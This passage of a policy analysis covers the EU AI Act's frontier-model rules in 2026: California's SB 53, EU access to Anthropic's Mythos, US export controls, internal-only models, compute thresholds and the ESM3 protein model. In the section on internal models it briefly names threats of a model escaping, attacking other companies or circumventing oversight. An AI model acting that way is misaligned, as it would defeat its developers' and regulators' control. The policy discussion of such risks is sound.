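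The overlap does not prove that American legislators copied the EU. California had debated a stricter bill in 2024, before the first draft of the Code, and both SB 53 and the Code build on safety policies that companies had already written. Schwab and colleagues also cite research by Gomez and others that found no direct EU counterpart to California's "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incidents".

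The EU and US state laws still reinforce each other. A developer that already writes a framework for California needs less work to satisfy the EU, and OpenAI, for example, covers both in one document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an American research group that evaluates models, draws mainly on the Code. The EU's rules would also become more important if Congress overrode the state laws, because Congress cannot override the AI Act.

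### Europe's wait for Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models raised the separate question of whether the EU could examine a dangerous model at all. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing such flaws before attackers did.

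The UK's AI Security Institute, which already had a working relationship with Anthropic, quickly tested the model and published its results. The Decoder reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency had held talks with Anthropic but had no direct access. The Commission would not say whether its AI Office had access, and the office could not yet demand it.

On 17 April the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, used the Code to argue that the EU had influence. He said it obliged Anthropic to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to RTÉ. This was a bold reading because, although Anthropic had promised to follow the Code, the duties behind it depend on a model being placed on the EU market.

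The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that the Parliament also invited Anthropic to a hearing on Mythos. Anthropic declined a meeting with members and with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP). OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model.

In late May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to learn more about Mythos and ask Anthropic to make it available in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* adds that the Commission wanted access for European companies, and that US officials had recently blocked wider distribution on security grounds. Anthropic then made a narrower offer to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's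 *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June.

On 12 June, before ENISA could use the offer, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, such as Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept access to the preview version while ENISA was cut off. The US government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations, according to *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (Euronews, 2026). On 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA's invitation had still not led to "effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

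ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)). It had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency still could not access (Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026)).

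The access came five weeks after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, which may have helped. However, Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and the Commission had announced no formal demand for the model. ENISA was testing Mythos to find flaws in European systems, whereas the AI Office would evaluate it to assess whether Anthropic had complied with the law.

### Washington's threats and controls

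The US government can pressure the EU through trade and can control American developers directly. The trade pressure intensified in August 2025. In a joint statement on 21 August, the EU and the US agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Four days later, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. The threat to limit chip exports is serious because Europe wants to build more data centres.

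In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the US if the EU did not change course. They included Mistral, which is itself subject to the EU's model rules. Later that month the US banned Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had helped negotiate the AI Act, from entering the country. The State Department objected to his role in regulating online platforms.

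These threats were mainly about digital taxes and platform laws, not the systemic-risk duties. The Commission fined X under the Digital Services Act that December, so American pressure does not always stop enforcement. The model rules have not yet been tested in this way.

The June export controls were a more direct form of power. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* calls the suspension the arrival of the "kill switch" Europeans had long feared. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but the US government can stop an American developer from supplying a model to anyone abroad. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the administration has created a licensing system in practice, although its scheme for testing models before release is formally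 voluntary.

In September 2026, frontier developers signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Meta, one of the six, accepted outside auditors when the White House asked, although it had refused to sign the EU's Code, which also calls for outside evaluation.

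#### Displacing or reinforcing the EU's rules

Slaughter and May warn that the AI Act could be "downstream" of testing arrangements made elsewhere. Independent testing before release could constrain developers more than the Act, which generally leaves testing to them. If American officials have already tested a model and negotiated its safeguards, the Model Report that the AI Office receives will describe decisions that are hard to change.

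The American measures could also make the EU's work easier. A company that has hired an auditor for the US government can give the same findings to the AI Office, which can also demand documents it needs to check compliance. The auditors may find problems that the Office's small staff would miss. These benefits depend on what the companies are allowed to share. As of early November, the US administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

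The two systems also have different aims. The June order controlled who could use the models, whereas Article 55 requires developers to reduce the risks their models create. An American authority satisfied about national security may care little about whether a model could manipulate European voters. The US measures can therefore replace some of the testing, but not the EU's own judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

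#### Hopes after the midterm elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The EU hopes a weakened Trump will make a global agreement on AI more likely, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

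The election helps less than hoped. A treaty needs the president's cooperation and a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and Trump can veto ordinary laws until January 2029. His administration also still controls export licences and most tariff decisions. A Democratic Congress could hold hearings, attach conditions to spending and make it more embarrassing for the administration to issue threats over EU regulation. It might also pass a federal law on frontier models if Trump accepted one, perhaps to override the state laws.

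### Models that never go on sale

The size of the EU's market gives it no leverage over a model that its developer does not sell. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

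Anthropic is right about that. An internal model can still escape, attack other companies or have its parameters stolen, and the company may use it to build stronger models. But the EU's rules apply mainly to models placed on the market, and the Commission's argument for covering some internal uses is weak for a model that only does research.

A developer could also sell a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger internal model. The AI Act would cover the smaller model, and the AI Office could ask how the company had trained it. But the larger model might remain outside the rules, and European regulators would then have no clear right to test it, even though the company was earning money in Europe from its abilities.

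California's SB 53 goes further than the EU's rules on internal use, because it requires large developers to manage and report the catastrophic risks that such use creates. OpenAI says its framework applies to internal models "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. That wording follows SB 53. California may therefore learn more than the Commission about the most secret models, even though its fines are small.

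Internal-only models would also make strict EU enforcement less effective. If the Commission made release in Europe much harder, a developer might release a model only outside Europe or keep it for internal research. The Commission would then have protected European users from the product but lost its best legal basis for examining the model.

### The only binding regulator, or a rule-maker without leverage

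California and South Korea also have binding laws on frontier models in force, but the strongest case for the EU's importance is that it alone combines broad duties to prevent harm with powers to test a model, restrict it and impose large fines. Of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU connects risk assessment to enforceable follow-up. A company can leave a voluntary accord, and a new US administration can abandon one, but repealing Article 55 would take a majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argued that the Code would be valuable for global governance as well as for Europe.

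Anton Leicht takes the opposing view, summarised by Schwab and colleagues, that countries without a frontier developer cannot constrain those that have one. He argues that technology laws could reach across borders when they attracted little political attention, which is no longer the case. He considers enforcement against American developers politically fragile now, and thinks no international agreement can bind a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. In his view, countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. Some members of the European Parliament have similar doubts about von der Leyen's ambition to shape the AI race, because most leading developers are outside the EU (Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026)).

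Leicht is persuasive about access, because Europe could not make Anthropic share Mythos in spring 2026 or overrule the US government in June. His claim that delays to the AI Act show the law has faltered is weaker, because the EU did not delay the duties on frontier developers. His advice to concentrate on how people use AI also faces the same objection that critics raised to the Franco-German-Italian paper in 2023.

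The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence of the EU's influence. They have rewritten safety documents to fit the Code and answered the AI Office's questions, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the EU had no leverage. But these concessions are small, and no developer has publicly said that the systemic-risk duties led it to delay a worldwide release or make an expensive change to a model.

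## How the model rules could be reopened

The Commission can change several parts of the model rules without a new law. The compute threshold is the easiest to change, because the Commission can raise or lower it unless a large majority in the Parliament or among governments objects. But closing most of the gaps exposed by the summer 2026 incidents would require an amending law, which opponents could also use to weaken the rules.

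### The routes and their dates

The dates below come from Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the amended Act, except any for the Digital Fitness Check, which the Act does not mention.

| Route | Who decides | Date | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act on Article 51 | Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Any time; the current power runs to August 2029 | The compute threshold; benchmarks for high-impact capabilities |
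| Delegated act on Annex XIII | Same | Same | Criteria for designating models individually |
| Delegated acts under Article 53 | Same | Same | What developers document and how they measure computation |
| New guidelines (Article 96) | Commission | Any time | The Commission's reading of the Act |
| Revised Code of Practice (Article 56) | AI Office, with developers and experts | No fixed date | Detailed measures for signatories |
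| Common rules (Article 56) | Commission, with a committee of national representatives | Only if the Code proves inadequate | Detailed measures for every developer |
| Reviews (Article 112) | Commission | 2 August 2028, 2029 and 2031 | Nothing directly, but they can lead to a proposal |
| Digital Fitness Check | Commission | Changes planned for the second half of its term, from about June 2027 | Nothing directly, but it can lead to a proposal |
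| Amending law | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Any time | Any of the model rules |

#### Delegated acts

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from every member state. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. Under the EU treaties, an objection requires the votes of 361 members of the Parliament, or of 20 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

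This favours the Commission. The Socialists, liberals, Greens and The Left together had 312 seats when the groups formed in July 2024, so they would need 49 more votes, most likely from the EPP, to stop a higher threshold. The eight member states whose leaders are on the September list calling for control of frontier models have enough population to block an amending law, but they could not stop a delegated act by themselves.

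The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, though acts already in force remain valid. The power renews automatically for another five years in August 2029 unless one of them opposes this at least three months earlier.

#### Guidelines, the Code and common rules

The Commission can rewrite its guidelines without anyone's consent. It could change how developers count computation, for example, or explain more precisely when internal use brings a model under the Act. It cannot use guidelines to remove the exemption for testing before release, because the exemption is in the Act itself.

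The Act directs the AI Office to encourage revision of the Code, particularly as standards emerge, but sets no date. A revised Code could restore a common scale of risk or make external evaluation harder to avoid. It would still bind only the companies that sign it, and fewer might sign a much stricter version.

Common rules would also bind Meta. The Commission can adopt them only if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if it finds the existing code inadequate. The Code was ready in time, and the Commission has found it adequate but must keep assessing it. According to the preamble of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), developers can rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. If the Commission reversed its assessment, signatories would lose that assurance and might have to wait for the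 new rules to replace it.

A European standard would also displace the Code, because the Act lets developers rely on a code only until a standard is available. This route is slow. The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023, and the first one appeared 41 months later, in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. At that pace, a request for model standards in January 2027 would produce the first one in mid-2030.

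#### Reviews and amending laws

By 2 August 2028 the Commission must report on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. In a separate report due the same day, it must cover standards for developing GPAI models with less energy and consider binding measures. The review of the whole Act is due a year later, and the Commission must propose amendments if it thinks they are appropriate. In 2031 it must assess enforcement and whether the EU needs a separate agency for it.

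None of these reviews is specifically about the compute threshold or Article 55. The most frequent, the annual review, covers only the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. The 2029 review comes about two months after the next European elections, so a new Parliament would handle any proposal. But the Commission does not have to wait, since Article 112 also requires it to propose amendments whenever necessary.

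Opponents of the model rules have one earlier date to aim at, 2 August 2027, when the extra time for older models to comply ends. A company with such models might want an extension. The AI Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, the Commission would have had to propose an extension by late November 2026. An urgent procedure could be much faster. In 2025 the EU took less than two months to postpone some of its corporate sustainability reporting rules.

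### What a threshold of 10^26 would change

The industry groups that attacked the threshold in 2025 had a reasonable premise, because computing power has grown quickly. Under the Commission's assumptions, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can perform 10^25 operations in less than two and a half days. A training run of that size no longer shows that a company is at the frontier.

In December 2026, however, Anthropic published evidence against a higher threshold. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities and some had used far fewer than 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

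"Most" allows for exceptions. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10^26, and guesses that several of the smaller Opus models used less. backslashN notes that the figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The EU also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data. If Anthropic left that out, its models would be closer to 10^26 under the EU's method.

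Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations would remove the presumption of high-impact capabilities from every model whose training compute falls between the two. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would then cross the threshold at about 1.1 trillion parameters, up from about 111 billion.

| Model | Training computation | Threshold of 10^25 | Threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
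| Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities, though Meta could contest this | No presumption, and probably no systemic-risk duties |
| Hypothetical frontier model, trained efficiently | 8 × 10^25 | Presumed | No presumption, but the duties apply if it matches the most advanced models |
| Hypothetical frontier model, trained at larger scale | 3 × 10^26 | Presumed | Presumed |
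| Hypothetical model distilled from a larger one | 6 × 10^24 | No presumption | No presumption |

If the threshold rose to 10^26, the developer of a frontier model trained with less compute than that would still have to notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties, because the threshold only creates a presumption. But the developer would first have to decide, without an agreed test, that its own model matched the most advanced ones. A company that wanted to avoid the duties could find a benchmark on which its model was slightly behind.

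#### What designation could restore

The Commission could respond by designating the model individually. A widely sold frontier model should meet several of the criteria in Annex XIII, and designation would bring back all four duties in Article 55.

It would not bring back the early warning that the present threshold gives. A developer planning a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations now has to notify the Commission at the planning stage. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before it goes on sale, so the Commission would usually act after the riskiest decisions about development and release.

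Designation would also take more staff. If ten developers each released three such models a year, the AI Office's safety unit of about 40 people might have to prepare 30 decisions, each of which would need its own reasons and could be challenged in court.

#### Which way the threshold should move

Article 51 allows the threshold to be changed when needed to reflect the state of the art. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more companies cross a fixed threshold, which strengthens the case for raising it. But better algorithms produce the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, for example, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026.

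McCandlish draws the second conclusion, arguing that regulators should also consider a model's capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research. He says that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation, presumably referring to California's SB 53. Anthropic called that law's threshold a starting point when it supported the bill, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for regulating large developers.

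The EU already uses that figure. Anthropic has signed the Code and has duties under the EU threshold, so it gives up little in Europe by recommending the same number elsewhere. But McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes the company trains more efficiently.

The disclosure makes it hard to justify simply raising the threshold to 10^26. If models below that figure can be at the frontier, the higher threshold would not reflect the state of the art. A better response to the complaint about weaker models is to let their developers contest the presumption more quickly, as the Code's chairs suggested in 2025. Lowering the threshold below 10^25 would catch more distilled models, but also many models well behind the leaders.

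#### Measures other than computation

The Commission could also adopt benchmarks or other indicators of capability by delegated act. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested one candidate in November 2026, though as a voluntary limit for developers, not for EU law. He published OpenAI's "pretraining loss" going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

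Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. For a text of N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)

where p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers often report it as perplexity, which is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower figure.

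Pachocki proposed that developers set common limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength but sees drawbacks in using it for a limit. Loss does not capture reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

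Using loss would create two more practical problems for the EU. Companies would have to test their models on the same text, calculate the result in the same way, and keep that text out of their training data. They would also know a model's final loss only after training it, whereas they can estimate computation in advance. Loss might work as one indicator among several, but it is a poor replacement for the computation threshold.

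### Biological models outside the definition

Changing the threshold would not help with specialised biological models, because the first question is whether they are GPAI models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that designs proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, while the developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the larger ones through a service with safety filters.

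Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They call this judgement subjective and cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real danger much.

Their legal argument is stronger. The Act defines a GPAI model as one that shows "significant generality", but does not define that phrase. Its preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, meet this requirement. The open version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. However, ESM3 works with proteins and does not take instructions or answer in human language, so it does not fit the rule of thumb in the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines also exclude models built for physical systems such as the weather.

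Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider when designating a systemic-risk model. This fits slightly oddly with the rule that the Commission can designate only GPAI models, because the criterion cannot bring in a model that is not general-purpose. It could still matter for a language model that also handles genetic data.

One figure in the paper looks wrong. Qureshi and colleagues say that the smallest ESM3 model took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, ten times the guidelines' figure for a GPAI model. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the Commission's approximation gives

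6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

which is about 165 times less. The published figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. If so, the version that anyone can download would fail the guidelines' computation test as well as their language test.

The Commission could close part of this gap by revising its guidelines, since they are not binding and already call for a case-by-case assessment. It would have to be careful about university laboratories, although the Act exempts models made solely for scientific research. Changing the definition of a GPAI model would be a firmer solution, but that requires an amending law.

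### Proposals to strengthen the rules

Much of what supporters of stricter rules asked for in autumn 2026 does not require changes to the model rules.

| Proposal | Who backs it | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Verify what developers report | The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain | Mainly staff, and perhaps a delegated act on measuring computation |
| Require outside testing of frontier models | Axel Voss, with international inspectors; the leaders behind the September call, as a request to companies | A stricter Code for signatories, or an amending law for everyone |
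| Make developers liable for harm during testing | Kim van Sparrentak | A separate liability law |
| Bring back wider liability rules | Voss and Alex Agius Saliba | A separate liability law |
| Cover internal use and testing in the AI Act | California's SB 53 is the nearest model for internal use | An amending law |

Article 53 lets the Commission adopt delegated acts that set detailed methods for measuring a model's training computation and energy use. This could help with verification by making developers' figures comparable and allowing others to check them. Its guidelines already explain how to estimate computation, but a delegated act would be binding. The AI Office would still need people to examine the records.

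In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement from 16 November 2026, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers also recommend that Europe expand its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. They want stronger testing for systems that are highly autonomous or hard to withdraw, and a faster pace for lower-risk uses. They advise against compromising existing legislation, so their first priority is close to that of the safety groups, which is to enforce the current Act properly.

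Gardhouse and colleagues, two of whom work at The Future Society, think enforcement alone will not be enough for AI agents. They argue that the Act treats a model or system as a fairly stable product whose risks a company can assess at set times. But an agent can take a long series of actions with outside tools, and its behaviour may change with its surroundings. They also point out that several companies often share responsibility for one agent, and perhaps none of them has all the information needed to control it. Periodic reports are of limited use to a regulator that may have to intervene while an agent is acting.

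A revised Code could require closer monitoring by model developers. It could do less about the many other companies that build and run agents, because the Code covers only providers of GPAI models.

Internal use is the hardest gap to close without new law. The Commission can argue that some internal uses already count as placing a model on the market, but it cannot extend that argument to all research and testing. An amendment could end the Article 2 exemption for the most capable models, but it would also have to change the definition of a GPAI model, which excludes models used for research before release. Legislators would need to decide how to apply such a rule to a model that stays on servers in California.

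### Proposals to weaken or merge them

The demands to weaken the model rules are less specific. In 2025 CCIA Europe and the German federation BDI wanted a different threshold, Meta wanted the whole Act paused, and Draghi favoured judging models after release. The Digital Fitness Check would give any of them another chance to argue for these changes.

A later law could copy techniques from the AI Omnibus, which moves machinery under another law. The Omnibus also treats high-risk systems that meet certain requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, as also meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. It requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where other product laws already protect people well enough for the Commission to limit some high-risk requirements.

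The same approach could be harmless or quite damaging if applied to models. Accepting one security audit for two EU laws would be sensible if the audit covered theft of a model's parameters. Accepting a test done for the US government as proof that a developer had reduced risks to Europeans would be riskier, since the US and the EU may have different priorities. A law could present both changes as removing duplication.

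### Why supporters may not want a new law

Only an amending law would fully fix the testing exemption, but its supporters could not control what else went into it, just as the Commission could not with the AI Omnibus. Negotiations over a proposal to cover internal models could also produce a threshold of 10^26 or a longer deadline for older models.

This is a real danger because the EPP and the groups to its right have a majority in the Parliament when they vote together. Governments that support stricter testing could block a law that only weakened the rules, but they would find it harder to reject a compromise that gave them outside evaluation of the largest models in return for exempting smaller ones. That might even be a good compromise, but probably not if many frontier models were trained with less computation than the new threshold.

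During a long negotiation, developers could also put off expensive compliance work in the hope of lighter duties, and the AI Office might hesitate to bring a difficult case under an article that was about to change. Civil society groups had asked the Commission in July 2025 not to reopen the Act, and the safety groups' letter of November 2026 relied on powers the Commission already had.

Even if the law is not reopened, the Commission can raise the threshold by delegated act, which supporters of the current figure would find hard to stop. They may therefore have more reason to watch the Commission's technical work on the threshold than to worry about a sudden attempt to repeal Article 55.

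Waiting for the full review also has drawbacks. The Commission might not propose changes before August 2029, and the Parliament and governments would then need time to agree on them. Throughout that period, developers could keep their strongest models for internal use, which is mostly outside the Act. The incidents of 2026 made politicians more willing to discuss testing and liability, but that willingness may fade.

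A separate liability law looks like the safest place to start because it would not require amending the AI Act, so the existing duties would remain in force if negotiations failed. It could give victims a claim for harm during testing. But it would not give the AI Office access to an internal model before something went wrong, so it could do only part of what an amendment to Article 2 would.
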